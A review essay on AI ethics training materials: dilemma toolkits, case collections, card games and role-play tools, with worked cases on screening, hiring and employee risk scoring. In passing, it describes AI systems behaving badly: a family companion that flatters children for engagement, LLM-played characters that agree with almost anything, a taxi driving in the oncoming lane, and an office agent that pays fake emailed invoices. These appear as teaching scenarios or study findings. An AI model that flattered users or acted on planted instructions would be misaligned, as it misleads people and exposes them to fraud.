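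If the team started from the problem, it would ask which cancers the service finds too late. Many may be in people who were never invited, in which case changing the invitation rule would help them more than any model could. But answering the question takes time, and patients already in the archive would wait longer for a tool that might help them. The service could also change the rule now, train a model on the archive, and ask patients at their next visit about breast tissue and hormone treatment. This would create a new problem, because the service would have to store very private information about a small group.

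Suppose the service collects this information and finds that 1,000 of the mammograms came from transgender patients. If six in every 1,000 images show cancer, the archive contains 1,800 cancers, six of them in this group. A model that misses 180 cancers has a miss rate of 10%. If two of those 180 were in this group, the overall rate would not show that the model had missed a third of the group's cancers.

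A single model for everyone is inexpensive and probably good for most patients, but it could fail this group without anyone noticing. A separate model isn't feasible because six cancers are too few to train one. The group's miss rate is also very uncertain. The model missed two of the six cancers, or 33%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. The service could train one model on all the images, have two radiologists read every image from this group whatever the model predicts, and pool results with other regions until there are enough cases to measure the miss rate.

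The epistemic dilemma comes up when the team asks what its miss rate measures. Some breast cancers grow so slowly that they would never harm the patient, yet the model gets full credit for finding them, even though treating them can do harm. The team can trust the measure, compare models and set a release date, or it can question everything, including what counts as a disease, and perhaps never release anything. A practical answer is to report results for aggressive and slow-growing cancers separately.

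### Recording reasons, and the comparison with koans

Domínguez Hernández and Galanos want teams to return to the dilemmas throughout a project and to include them in reports about a system's limits. They suggest auditing the reasons practitioners give for choosing one option over another. They also encourage teams to look for ways to avoid having to choose, including non-technical ones.

In the screening project, the team might write that it used the archive because collecting new data would take two years, that the archive left out people the service never invited, and that the service had agreed to change its invitations. An auditor could then check whether the service had done so. But the paper gives no template for such a record and doesn't explain who should audit it or what makes a reason good enough, so a team could choose the cheapest option and pass the audit with a fluent justification.

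The researchers compare their dilemmas to koans, the paradoxical riddles that Zen Buddhist teachers give to meditation students. A student can't solve a koan by ordinary reasoning, but contemplating it over time is meant to change how the student sees the problem. Therapists have used everyday dilemmas in a similar way, and the researchers ask why machine learning practitioners shouldn't do the same.

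The comparison with koans gives a good reason not to settle a hard choice with the first available formula. But a screening team that spends a year on a dilemma, as a student might on a koan, could delay other people's treatment. The comparison also fits badly with the proposed audit, because an auditor needs reasons that an outsider can assess, and a koan is supposed to take the student beyond such reasons.

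### Are these really dilemmas?

Most choices in the screening project are closer to value tensions than to true dilemmas, because a team could soften them by combining options. Much of the remaining difficulty comes from a shortage of money or time. The paper partly acknowledges this by warning against treating the dilemmas as clear-cut choices. Using the word "dilemma" is still risky, because a manager who applies it to an underfunded project may avoid explaining why the project lacks funding.

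The opportunity dilemma also assumes that either the data or the problem comes first. Domínguez Hernández, Owen and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical, political and epistemic implications of machine learning (mis)information classification*, found that in practice each shapes the other. Over about eight months, two social researchers met regularly with two data scientists who were building a model to detect misinformation on social media. The data scientists had a problem in mind from the start, but they used fact-checkers' verdicts from Google and posts from Twitter partly because these were easy to get.

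Fact-checkers mostly examine doubtful claims, so about 95% of the roughly 13,000 claims were misinformation. The team decided against balancing them with true stories from trusted news outlets, because the model might then learn to distinguish the original claims from the added stories instead of truth from falsehood.

One example used to support the scale dilemma is weak, so the case for local projects has to rest on better ones. To show that too much data can hurt, the toolkit paper quotes a medical imaging study by Antun and colleagues, which found that "more samples may yield poorer performance", and connects the finding to social factors. That study tested software that reconstructs an image from a scanner's raw measurements. The "samples" are measurements of one patient, so the result doesn't show what happens when more patients are added to a dataset. *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction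 for Cardiac MRI* summarises the study's other findings, neither of which involves social factors: tiny changes in the measurements can badly distort the image, and a small tumour may not show up.

The epistemic dilemma is the least useful as written, because no developer can build a classifier partly on objectivism and partly on relativism. It becomes useful when a team narrows it to a question such as whose verdict counts as true. For most of 2020, Western media dismissed the claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan. Fact-checkers changed their position in 2021, and during the controversy Facebook automatically labelled a news article critical of the World Health Organization as misinformation, then had to correct the label. A model trained on the earlier verdicts would repeat such mistakes.

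In the misinformation project, this narrower question affected several decisions. The data scientists kept only claims on which the fact-checkers agreed. They had to classify "half true" claims one way or the other, and counted them as misinformation. Accuracy would have been misleading, since a model that labelled every claim as misinformation would be right 95% of the time, so they reported a score for each category that combines precision with the true positive rate. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues recommended that developers publish a model's uncertainty and test it separately by language, place and topic, which would let a large system keep some local checks.

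The project shows that such questions come up in real work, but it did not test the toolkit. The team organized its findings by the steps of building a model and called the points where a choice could change the result "contingencies". Practitioners would probably find this arrangement easier to use, because it places each question at a step where the answer can still change the result.

The toolkit paper, by Domínguez Hernández and Galanos, reports no trial with practitioners, so nobody knows whether its three dilemmas lead to better decisions than an unstructured conversation. It has also had a small audience, with seven citations listed on its University of Bristol page. The misinformation project gives some reason for caution about what discussion achieves. *‘We have opened a can of worms’* (Domínguez Hernández and Owen, 2024) reports that the data scientists accepted the ethical concerns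 but considered them outside the project's remit. They published their first results on the original schedule, without mentioning the joint work.

None of the three dilemmas is directly about whether to build a system at all, the question Selbst and colleagues would put first. In a London talk, Galanos (2025, *Artificial Intelligence*) later considered a related question, whether to respond to powerful technology companies by joining in and reshaping their systems or by refusing and dismantling them. Companies can use participation to make exploitative practices look normal, while abolition can overlook people's right to use technology for their own ends. Galanos again does not choose between the two responses and treats them as overlapping, depending on the context and on who holds power.

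### The case for formulas

In *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) acknowledge such criticisms but still find four uses for computational work. It can diagnose a problem by measuring it, make people define it explicitly, show what technical methods cannot do, and draw public attention to an old injustice.

Measurement finds harms that discussion would probably miss. Coots and colleagues' audit showed that leaving out race and gender did not make a lending model fair, though people in a seminar might well have assumed it did.

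Proofs about the limits of technical methods are even harder to replace. Jon Kleinberg, one of Abebe's co-authors, helped prove that reasonable fairness conditions can conflict. A team could discuss fairness at length without discovering this, and might promise the public something impossible. Once the team knows the result, it can stop looking for a design that meets every condition and argue about which one to give up.

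Explicit definitions also make it easier to see when a promise can't be checked. The screening team might sincerely agree that its model should work equally well for transgender patients. If the team has to write that the miss rates must be within five points of each other, someone will notice that six cancers are too few to show whether the model meets the target. Critics can also dispute a specific number more easily than a general commitment.

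But a formula can also protect a system from criticism. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes students who saw that an algorithm gains a "Teflon coating" when it passes a mathematical fairness check, because a challenger must then dispute both the algorithm and the published mathematics that certified it. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of corrections that users apply to vendor-controlled early warning systems, adds that splitting results by group does not change how the data were collected or how the outcome was defined. The study still uses fairness metrics, but does not claim that they reveal structural injustice.

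These arguments support asking the toolkit's questions before and alongside the calculations, but they give little reason to drop the calculations. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) criticizes treating fairness and accuracy as inherently in conflict. In Upstart's dispute with its monitor, that conflict largely disappeared when the monitor judged the models on loan default alone. Discovering this required both questioning the company's error measure and calculating another one.

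## What do collections of dilemma scenarios contain, and how are they written?

The three dilemmas of Domínguez Hernández and Galanos are general, so a team discussing them has to bring its own case. Other groups have published more detailed material, produced in four ways.

Princeton University's *Case Study PDFs* lists six cases that philosophers and engineers there invented. The Association of Nordic Engineers and its partners had practitioners discuss cases at an online event in 2020 and published the results as *Addressing Ethical Dilemmas in AI*. The AI Incident Database records real harms and near misses. It held over 400 incidents when Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023) tried it in a classroom for *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness*, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed 962. Whittlestone and colleagues (2019) and Sanderson, Douglas and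 Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, list conflicting values instead of telling stories.

| Source | Number | Fields | Format | Questions for discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton University | 6 cases | Health care, sound identification, schools, policing, hiring, public administration | Fictional stories of 5 to 10 pages | Questions throughout the story, such as what a company loses by hiring only for efficiency |
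| *Addressing Ethical Dilemmas in AI* | 4 cases | Companion robots, workplace monitoring, healthy ageing, exam grades | Group discussions | What are engineers responsible for, and who should answer for the outcome? |
| AI Incident Database | At least 962 incidents by 2025 | Many, including self-driving cars, language models and health care | Short records linked to news reports | In the classroom trial: who was responsible, who was harmed, and what happened afterwards? |
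| Whittlestone and colleagues | 4 tensions | Public services, prediction, personalisation, automation | A paragraph each | Could something that benefits most people harm a smaller group, or cause harm later? |
| Sanderson and colleagues | 10 interactions | Any machine learning system | Short summaries of research | None |

### An invented hiring system

According to Princeton University's *Case Study Methodology*, the authors based each story on existing technology to avoid sensationalism. They told it from several people's points of view so that readers would look for the pressures behind a decision instead of a villain. Each story is long because it covers several connected dilemmas, so the collection mainly suits groups that can read a case before discussing it.

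Princeton University's *Hiring by Machine* (2018) is about Strategeion, a fictional American software company founded by veterans that mostly hires veterans. When almost 100 people start applying for each job, its engineers build a program called PARiS, which rates résumés by how closely they resemble those of successful employees. It soon rejects about 80% of applicants. One of them is Hermann, a computer science student in Berlin who uses a wheelchair. Because so many employees are former soldiers, PARiS has learned to associate an interest in sport with success at the company, and Hermann's résumé shows no such interest.

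The story then sets out three objections. Hermann thinks it unfair to judge him on something irrelevant to the job. A friend argues that PARiS illegally discriminates against disabled people by using sport as a proxy. Employees object that nobody asked them before using their résumés to train the program. The company also has a serious moral reason for favouring veterans, because the 2008 recession hit them hard.

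In the story, many of the company's veterans also use wheelchairs. If PARiS accepted most veterans in wheelchairs and rejected most civilians in wheelchairs, the overall rejection rate for wheelchair users could look normal, and a simple fairness metric could miss the problem.

Writers who invent a scenario can put several conflicts into one story, but they can also leave out real difficulties. For example, Strategeion's staff can tell Hermann exactly which factor counted against him, which a real company may not know.

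### Cases from engineers and from the news

The Nordic event brought together engineers from across Europe and the United States. Most of those who answered a questionnaire beforehand knew of several AI ethics guidelines, but the answers showed that engineers were not actively using many of them. Four groups then each discussed a case, imagined that everyone in the world used the product, and asked what its developers might have overlooked.

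The resulting report consists mainly of recommendations, so another team could not use its four cases as written. It is also inconsistent about whether the participants or the organisers chose the cases. But the discussions raised conflicts an outsider might not think of. For example, participants wanted a "no-blame" culture like that of aviation, where people can report mistakes without fear, but they also wanted penalties for clearly unethical practice. A company investigating a biased model would have to promise its staff protection before it knew whether the cause was a mistake or clearly unethical practice.

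The Online Ethics Center hosts a case based on practitioners' experience. Kelly Joyce and Kris Unsworth did fieldwork and interviews with computer scientists and engineers to find out what ethical challenges they faced with algorithms. Their team used the results to write the case, then tested it in several classrooms and revised it.

A database of aviation accidents inspired the AI Incident Database. In the trial by Feffer and colleagues, students on a graduate course spent 80 minutes with it. Each student browsed ten incidents and answered questions about one of them. Teams of four then looked for an incident missing from the database and submitted a report on it.

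Thirty students completed questionnaires both before and after the class, and two-thirds reported more motivation to take the course. Before the class, most considered fairness or safety the most urgent value. Afterwards, more chose safety or accountability and fewer chose fairness, privacy or transparency. The researchers suspect this happened because the database contains many accidents involving self-driving cars and many incidents in which nobody faced serious consequences. If they are right, the choice of cases influences which values readers put first. But the trial had no control group, and two of the three researchers taught the course, so it is weak evidence about learning.

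Much of what enters this database depends on what journalists choose to report. *From Incidents to Insights* accepts the criticism that relying on media reports limits what people can learn about why systems failed. The students' questions covered who caused the harm and who suffered it, but not what the developers would have had to give up to prevent it. Without that information, readers can learn to recognise a harm, but they aren't presented with a dilemma. The database also can't record the harm done when a company holds back a useful system.

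### Lists of values that conflict

Whittlestone and colleagues describe four tensions: better services versus privacy, accurate predictions versus equal treatment, personalised services versus solidarity between citizens, and the convenience of automation versus human dignity. They are broad enough to apply almost anywhere, so a team still has to work out what each means for its own system.

Sanderson and colleagues collected published findings on how six properties affect each other: accuracy, robustness, fairness, privacy, explainability and transparency. Some of these help each other; for instance, one method can both protect privacy and make a model harder to attack. Other findings involve a third property that a team might not check. For example, differential privacy adds random noise to make it harder to recover any one person's data. This usually reduces overall accuracy only slightly,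 but it can reduce accuracy much more for minorities, so a team that weighed only privacy against average accuracy would miss the effect on fairness.

The list has weaknesses. It cites recent research as showing that making a model fairer never improves its accuracy, under any definition of fairness. Coots and colleagues' lending audit is a counterexample, because adding race and gender to the model corrected its errors and brought prices closer to each person's risk. The list also leaves out accountability, partly because accountability is hard to quantify.

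A follow-up paper, *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2024), compares five ways to settle such conflicts. The crudest is to pick one value and ignore the other. A team can also accept some loss of one value and add safeguards, chart how each design affects each value, or give every option a weighted score. In the paper's example of a chart, a bank could make its login system 10% more accurate by using customers' faces as well as their voices, but would have to collect more personal data.

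The fifth way comes from medical ethics and sets six conditions for overriding one value in favour of another. The team must have a stronger reason for the value it chooses, a realistic chance of achieving its purpose, and no morally preferable alternative. It must also override the other value as little as possible, limit the damage, and treat everyone affected impartially. These conditions still require judgement, so two careful teams could apply them differently.

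### The AIOLIA training framework

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes training produced by AIOLIA, an EU-funded project. The training combines invented cases with a procedure for working through them, and is for engineers, policymakers, students and members of committees that review research projects.

The framework has two main sources. The first is ALTAI, the European Commission's 2020 self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. Its seven requirements are human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. The second is work on six European use cases, in which universities and companies translated ethical requirements into practical measures. These use cases were also the basis for the training scenarios.

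Participants have four tasks. They first identify ethical issues using a checklist with three questions for each ALTAI requirement. One question is whether a human supervisor can override the system. Reviewers get six more questions about the system's purpose and users. Critics of checklists worry that people will tick boxes instead of thinking, so Prégent and Grinbaum have groups debate the questions and add their own.

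Next, participants match each issue to a requirement, which makes them explain why the issue matters. Several answers may be reasonable. Profiling employees' behaviour, for instance, could be a problem of privacy, fairness, transparency or human agency.

In the third task, participants choose measures from a portfolio of 119 and can also write their own. Some measures are technical, such as letting people pause or reverse automated decisions. Others are organisational, such as setting limits on how long to keep data, and some are both. Human agency and oversight has the most measures (32), and transparency has the fewest (11).

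Finally, they look for tensions, where a measure that serves one requirement weakens another. Audit logs, for example, make it easier to hold people accountable but create privacy risks. Participants look for measures that serve both requirements, and they justify any trade-off that remains.

The main exercises allow at most eight measures because, without a limit, participants often want to choose dozens. Every requirement is then covered, and nobody has to decide which matters most. If each measure serves one requirement, a group that chooses three for privacy has five left for the other six requirements, so at least one has no measure.

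This limit makes requirements compete even when a company with more time or money could satisfy them all. It is a good way to practise setting priorities, but it doesn't show whether two measures conflict. Groups can also get around it by choosing vague measures, because building safety into the development, release and operation of a system counts as one measure, just as displaying a confidence score does.

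The timetable leaves little room for the fourth task, discussing tensions. The trainers' notes allow 5 minutes for reading, 30 for finding issues, 10 for matching them to requirements and 45 for choosing measures, which fills the 90 minutes of group work. Discussing tensions is optional and takes at least 15 minutes more, though groups may still get to it in the general discussion afterwards.

The framework has three kinds of exercise. Short dilemmas serve as a warm-up or as the main exercise for beginners, and the paper includes three:

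- A user who is panicking asks a chatbot for privacy. Should it alert a teacher, parent or doctor, and should it tell the user?
- A manager leaves an experienced assistant off a committee because software has rated her deference to executives as a security risk.
- An empty driverless car is waiting at a red light when it calculates that another car will hit a pedestrian. Should it move forward and block the other car, or stay where it is?

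In mock reviews, participants assess a proposed system. One system drafts a report on any chest X-ray that it classes as normal with more than 95% confidence, and a radiologist can accept the report with one click. For these images, the screen shows only the draft and the confidence score, so the radiologist can easily approve a report without examining the X-ray, even though a human seems to be in charge. Another review concerns a talking companion for families. People in its trial used it 42% more when it avoided disagreeing with them, so the company has a commercial reason to make it flatter children.

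Design exercises put participants in the role of engineers. In one, a patient asks a self-driving taxi to pick them up at a hospital entrance instead of around the corner. The taxi does so and blocks an ambulance, and a remote operator takes two minutes to step in. Participants decide how far the taxi should follow passengers' wishes and when it should call for help.

### The assistant who followed instructions

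The committee case appears both as a short dialogue and as a mock review. An invented company, NorthBridge, is testing PhiShield, software meant to protect the company from criminals who pose as executives by email. PhiShield analyses employees' emails and their reactions to simulated attacks, then gives each person a risk score from 0 to 100.

Evelyn, a senior assistant, has worked for her employer for twenty years. A new manager leaves her off the executive committee because PhiShield has flagged her for "authority bias", a tendency to do what leaders ask. In the dialogue version, she resigns. A sample dashboard in the review shows a score of 90 for someone who answers executives within three minutes, rarely departs from procedure and writes phrases such as "Right away".

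A group could first ask whether leaving Evelyn off the committee made the company safer. If she had stayed in her job, she would presumably still have received executives' emails, so a fake one could have fooled her. NorthBridge reports a 19% fall in successful clicks in phishing tests, but this doesn't show that changing the committee helped. The exclusion therefore probably fails two of the six conditions in Sanderson and colleagues' follow-up, because it had little chance of achieving its purpose and there were better alternatives. The harder question is how closely NorthBridge may monitor its staff to prevent fraud.

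The table gives one possible answer to the exercise, with measures adapted from the portfolio.

| Issue | ALTAI requirement | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| The manager used a security score to decide who sits on a committee | Human agency and oversight | Use the score only for security training |
| Evelyn had no way to appeal | Human agency and oversight | Create a way to challenge decisions based on the score |
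| Nobody had told her that the score could affect her role | Transparency | Tell staff how the system may affect them |
| The manager gave her only a brief explanation | Transparency | Explain each score in enough detail for the employee to dispute it |
| The software analyses the wording and timing of everyday emails | Privacy and data governance | Collect only what security training needs |
| The software treats normal parts of an assistant's job as warning signs | Fairness | Compare scores by job and by age |
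| Employees can't see how confident the software is in their score | Technical robustness and safety | Show how uncertain each score is |
| Nobody is clearly responsible for harm caused by the score | Accountability | Make a named person responsible for finding and correcting harm |

The comparison by age is included because NorthBridge's security department blames the problem on senior staff "trained decades ago". A human made the final decision in Evelyn's case, so a general rule requiring that would not have helped her.

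The list already has eight measures, but none of them would stop a fake email from working. NorthBridge could require staff to confirm unusual requests for money or data by phone. This would protect the company without judging anyone's character, but the group would have to drop another measure to include it. Removing the display of uncertainty would probably matter least, since the score would no longer affect anyone's role. Removing the comparison by age would avoid an awkward investigation, but the company might never learn that the software rates older staff as riskier.

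Some conflicts would remain. If PhiShield stopped analysing everyday emails, it might miss people who need training. If NorthBridge explained the scores fully, employees could lower theirs by waiting ten minutes before replying, which would make nobody safer. Appeals require records of how the software calculated a score, so the company would have to keep some of the data it had hoped not to store. Even if the score were accurate, the company would have to decide whether it may treat a loyal employee as a risk because of something she has not done.

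### Eleven pilot sessions

Prégent and Grinbaum tested the framework in eleven sessions between April and October 2026. The 432 participants included 298 students, 62 members of research ethics committees, 39 experts who review EU-funded projects, and 18 policymakers. Only 15 were AI researchers and engineers, all in one session in Serbia. One session had 250 engineering students in groups of 25, although the framework's recommended maximum is seven.

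Participants raised ethical questions easily but struggled to turn them into practical measures, so the framework now has them match issues to requirements first. They also found it hard to describe tensions, so that task now comes at the end, when they already have measures to compare.

Beginners tended to reach extreme conclusions quickly, for example that nobody should build a system because it might be biased. Technical experts sometimes spent most of their time on one technical problem. Reviewers often wanted to fix everything at once and had trouble judging what was feasible.

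Participants' professions also influenced which issues they started with. Those with legal training quickly focused on privacy and discrimination, while many engineers started with robustness and safety. Policymakers and people from civil society often started with discrimination and well-being. Because a group can choose only eight measures, where it starts could affect the result. A group of engineers working on Evelyn's case might use most of its measures to make the score more accurate and never give her a way to appeal. Mixed groups would probably notice more, though the pilots didn't test this.

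The trainers recorded their observations informally and did not measure learning. The sessions show that people can complete the exercises and show where they get stuck, but not whether they make better decisions afterwards. Prégent and Grinbaum leave that question to future research.

### What the collections leave out

Most of the cases involve a finished or nearly finished product and a person it might harm. Hiring, health care and surveillance are common settings. These cases make good stories, but many of the choices practitioners face are less dramatic. For example, Upstart's argument with its monitor over 4.8 points of error had no character like Hermann or Evelyn, and an author looking for a dramatic case would probably pass over it.

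The stories also contain few useful numbers. Readers of *Hiring by Machine* learn that PARiS rejects 80% of applicants but not how many good candidates it rejects in each group. Without those figures, they can debate what fairness means but can't learn from the case that two definitions of it are incompatible. A table of results like the one in the lending example would supply the missing numbers without making the story much longer.

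AIOLIA's portfolio has no measures for environmental harm, which was outside the project's scope. Its exercises are also written as if the company will carry out whatever the group recommends. Engineers at the Nordic event discussed corporate pressure and the need to protect whistleblowers, but no AIOLIA example covers what an engineer should do if a manager rejects all eight measures. Participants may recommend abandoning a system, but the exercises are mainly about improving it.

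AI agents are another gap. The Princeton stories and the Nordic discussions predate today's agents, which can carry out long tasks with little supervision. AIOLIA covers some relevant problems. One of its design exercises is a game in which characters run by language models try to persuade players to sign political petitions and reward them for arguing well. In another, a self-driving taxi drives 500 metres in the oncoming lane without calling for help. The portfolio also includes a measure to keep highly autonomous systems within the limits their provider or user has set. But none of the published examples is about an office agent with access to someone's email, files and money.

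Such a case would be easy to write. Suppose NorthBridge gives an agent some of Evelyn's work, including paying invoices that arrive by email. Like Evelyn, the agent is useful because it follows instructions quickly, which also makes it vulnerable to fake ones. If a person spends one minute reviewing each of 200 payments a day, the reviews take more than three hours, and the person may stop reading carefully. If the agent can pay anything under €500 without approval, a criminal can send many small invoices. The agent could check invoices against old emails, but it would have to search employees' private messages.

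### When two options are too few

The driverless car dilemma allows only two answers, move forward or stay. This makes it quick to explain and forces everyone to take a position, which suits a warm-up. But it also excludes options an engineer would want to ask about, such as sounding the horn, flashing the lights or sending a warning to the other vehicle.

A better design may ease many of the tensions that Whittlestone and colleagues describe. The medical ethics conditions also require people to look for a morally preferable alternative, which participants can't do when the author has fixed the options. In Evelyn's case, the phone call was a better option than keeping her off the committee or ignoring the risk of fraud.

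A discussion question in *Hiring by Machine* has a similar problem. Readers act as a hiring manager and choose between preserving the company's culture and looking for a wider range of people. The staff had come to trust PARiS because its shortlists matched the ones they would have made themselves, but the story mentions no check of the résumés it rejected. Reading a random sample of those résumés would be a sensible first step whichever side the manager took.

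Two-option dilemmas may be especially unhelpful for beginners, the main audience for AIOLIA's short dilemmas. In the pilots, beginners already tended to argue as if a company must either accept an AI system completely or reject it. Trainers could keep the speed of the format, which dilemma card games also use, by asking the group to choose first and then giving them ten minutes to find a third option.

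## How do cards, role-play and drills structure a discussion, and what do participants gain?

When a group discusses a written case, the most senior person may do most of the talking, and people may raise only the issues their profession has taught them to see. Discussion tools add rules about who speaks, whose interests they speak for and what the group must decide. Their designers expect these rules to improve reasoning mainly by getting people to take another person's viewpoint, giving everyone a turn, making the group rank its values and giving members a shared vocabulary for the problem.

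### Arguing on someone else's behalf

In *Value Cards*, Shen, Deng and colleagues (2021) had computer science students choose a model for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Their deck has three kinds of card. Each of the eight Model Cards gives one model's accuracy, false positive rate, false negative rate (the share of reoffenders the model had cleared) and the gaps in these numbers between Black and white defendants. The researchers built the models from ProPublica's data on 3,000 defendants and picked eight that do well on some measures and badly on others.

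Four Persona Cards each describe a group of people and the measure they care about most. Judges want accuracy, defendants want fewer false positives, community members want fewer false negatives, and fairness advocates want smaller gaps between Black and white defendants. Three Checklist Cards list points to consider about values, stakeholders (the people a system affects) and impacts.

The researchers tried the deck over Zoom in September 2020, in a course at Carnegie Mellon University. Students took a quiz on the metrics, read the Model Cards and each picked a model. In teams of four, they then discussed which model to recommend to policymakers and wrote a short proposal. They filled in a survey immediately afterwards and took a second quiz a week later. All 14 teams had the Model Cards. Three teams had only those, three also had the checklists, four had the cards and the personas, and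 four had everything. Fifty-six students agreed to let the researchers use their data.

These students had real error rates to argue about, unlike readers of *Hiring by Machine*. Ten teams agreed on a model. One of them started from the presumption of innocence and concluded that the choice should give strong weight to the false positive rate. Another team never agreed because it could not decide how to trade off the two kinds of error.

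The personas had mixed effects. Some students spoke convincingly for defendants who feared a false label. Others could not imagine themselves in the role, and one reported that the card "made me defensive" and less willing to consider anyone else's position. After the discussion, students rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood all four viewpoints. Teams with every card averaged 6.3, but teams with personas and no checklist averaged 5.7, about the same as teams with only the Model Cards (5.8). Teams with checklists and no personas had the lowest average, 5.0, perhaps because working through the checklist used up their time.

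Each of these averages comes from three or four teams, so one unusually good or bad discussion could have shifted it. Still, this is the only one of these studies that compared groups with and without assigned viewpoints, and it found no clear benefit from the personas alone. Shen and colleagues suggest presenting the personas in a story or letting students write their own.

### A round of Judgment Call

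In the game Judgment Call, players write in character before they debate. Stephanie Ballard, Karen Chappell and Kristen Kennedy published it in 2019 for industry product teams and tried it in two industry workshops. The game draws on value sensitive design, in which designers work out whom a product affects and what those people value. One player facilitates the game, which has four stages of 10 to 15 minutes each.

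Suppose a team is designing a home camera that detects when an older person living alone has fallen and alerts a relative. In the first stage, the players list everyone the product affects, including the resident, the daughter who receives the alerts and the carer who visits every morning. They also list people the product leaves out, such as residents with no relative to alert.

In the second stage, each player gets a random combination of a stakeholder, a value and a stance, and writes a product review to match. One player gets the daughter, reliability and a positive stance, and praises the bathroom camera for catching a fall that nobody would otherwise have noticed until morning. A second gets the carer, privacy and a negative stance, and complains that the camera filmed her helping the resident wash. A third gets the resident, privacy and a positive stance, and writes that she would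 rather have a camera than move to a care home, where she would have even less privacy.

The value conflict appears in the third stage, when the players read the reviews and look for problems. The daughter and the carer have written about the same camera in the same room. Until then, the team could have listed safety and privacy as separate requirements and assumed that it would meet both. The resident's review complicates the conflict, because her consent does not resolve the carer's objection.

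In the fourth stage, the team looks for solutions. Say the camera detects 95 of every 100 falls, and a sensor that records only outlines detects 85. Using the sensor in the bathroom would protect the carer, but it would miss ten more falls per 100. The team could instead keep the camera and give the carer a button that pauses it for 30 minutes, since the carer is with the resident during that time. That would resolve most of the conflict between the daughter and the carer, but the team would still have to decide who may see images of the resident washing when she is alone.

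Because players get their stance at random, someone who likes the camera may have to write the angry review. This could help people see objections they would normally dismiss, but it could also produce complaints no real carer would make.

### Language models as fellow players

For *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), Seo, Jang and colleagues built an online version of Judgment Call in which three students play with three characters run by a language model. The characters are a social welfare student who worries about people on the margins, a philosophy student who stresses duties and worst cases, and an engineering student who wants practical solutions. A fourth program facilitates by giving out turns, keeping time and summarising. All four ran on GPT-4o, now an old model.

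Forty-five science and engineering undergraduates, in 15 groups, discussed a contact lens that records what its wearer sees, an idea from the television series *Black Mirror*. Several students said the program's characters raised points that a group of engineers would have missed. One student kept wondering whether one character, a welfare student, would be satisfied with a proposed solution, which suggests that people can keep a viewpoint in mind even when it comes from a program.

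However, the characters accepted almost anything the students proposed, objecting only to extreme claims, such as that engineers need not care about ethics. Students therefore heard new ideas but few counterarguments, and they rated their classmates higher for contributions, variety of views and influence. Yet they put 59 of their 74 questions (80%) to the characters. An even spread would have been 60%, because each student could question three characters but only two classmates. Students explained that questioning a classmate might seem confrontational. The characters made it easier to speak up, but they also let students avoid disagreeing with each other, and that disagreement is much of the reason to play in a group.

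Students were also less forgiving of the characters than of people. When the welfare student character suggested putting an LED in the lens, one participant stopped trusting it, then admitted that they would have explained the problem to a human welfare student. Teams in real companies need practice at that kind of explanation.

### Forcing a choice between values

*The Moral-IT Deck* (Urquhart and Craigon, 2021) uses a format closer to a card game, with 52 cards in four suits: ethics, law, privacy and security. Most cards have an open question about "your technology", such as how it protects people's identities. The aces have more provocative questions, such as what the most embarrassing thing about the technology is.

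Groups use the deck with a large printed board. They describe their technology and its main ethical risk, choose the five cards most relevant to that risk, and rank them from least to most important. Then they write their reasons on sticky notes, add safeguards under each card, and note anything that might stop those safeguards from working.

Twenty people tried this in five workshops of about two and a half hours each. Four groups were researchers discussing technology they were building together. The fifth came from industry and discussed tracking drivers for car insurance.

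Some groups ranked the cards by comparing two at a time and moving the winner up. The industry group had to decide whether bias mattered more than customers' autonomy. One member called bias "in ethical terms the worst", another joked that she had "trumped us", and a third gave way. Ranking made the group state a priority it might otherwise have left vague. But the published exchange contains hardly any argument for that priority, and the discussion ended because people yielded. A ranking also doesn't show how much more one value matters than another, or whether the two conflict at all.

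*Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit with 24 Value-Harm Cards, 14 for values that a good design promotes and 10 for values that it must protect. A companion library describes eight things AI can do, such as forecasting. In the first version, each card had a seven-point slider for rating a design, but the team later dropped the numerical ratings.

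Thirty designers rated this version after watching two videos of it, without using it. They gave it 6.47 out of 7 for usefulness and 5.57 for how likely they were to adopt it. Twenty-six hesitated because they would have to leave the software they normally work in. Twenty-one questioned the sliders, and one asked how a 5 on trust differed from a 6. The researchers removed the sliders and moved the cards to FigJam, an online whiteboard that many designers already use. They also added a blank map with one value along each axis, where designers can place their ideas.

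Twelve designers then each spent about 45 minutes using the new version to design an AI service for students or city residents. One had sketched a study tool that suggests a break when it detects stress. Placing the autonomy card next to the creativity support card made this designer realise that the tool was taking a decision away from the student, and they restructured the whole idea. Another had planned a personalised neighbourhood feed for each resident and, after using the map, kept those feeds but added one that everybody shares.

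In both cases, putting two values side by side led to a new design, whereas ranking them would only have put one above the other. The map is therefore more promising than the Moral-IT board for tensions that engineering can ease. In a true dilemma, the group still has to choose between the values, and the board at least requires that choice.

Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues also claim that designers rethink their ideas more if they see the harm cards early. Those who saw them in the first ten minutes made 3.26 major revisions on average, compared with 1.84 for the others. But the researchers didn't assign designers to see the cards early or late, and anyone who saw them early had more time left for revisions. The figures also can't be simple averages of revisions per person, because twelve or fewer people who each make a whole number of revisions cannot average 3.26 or 1.84.

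### Giving everyone a turn

Senior people can dominate a discussion even when everyone has cards. Researchers at IBM and the University of Maryland had seen this in earlier workshops and built an online tool that assigns turns. The tool, described in *Responsible & Inclusive Cards* (Elsayed-Ali, Berger and colleagues, 2023), shows a question and names the person who should respond. That person can answer, pass or open the question to everyone.

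The tool has 106 questions in four suits (history, stakeholders, impact, and practices) and four levels of difficulty, from a project's basic aims to ways of preventing harm. The researchers made six versions. The first picked names and questions at random and sometimes repeated them, so the second picked every player once before returning to anyone. Later versions added a box for the topic, because players could not tell whether a question was about one product or the whole industry. The last version added a timer.

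Five teams at a large technology company, 21 people in total, played for 45 minutes and then discussed the experience for 15. Some teams found specific things to change. A team in Brazil realised that some of its clients' audiences could not read its English slides. Another team knew little about the visitors to its website, so it decided to ask them for permission to contact them.

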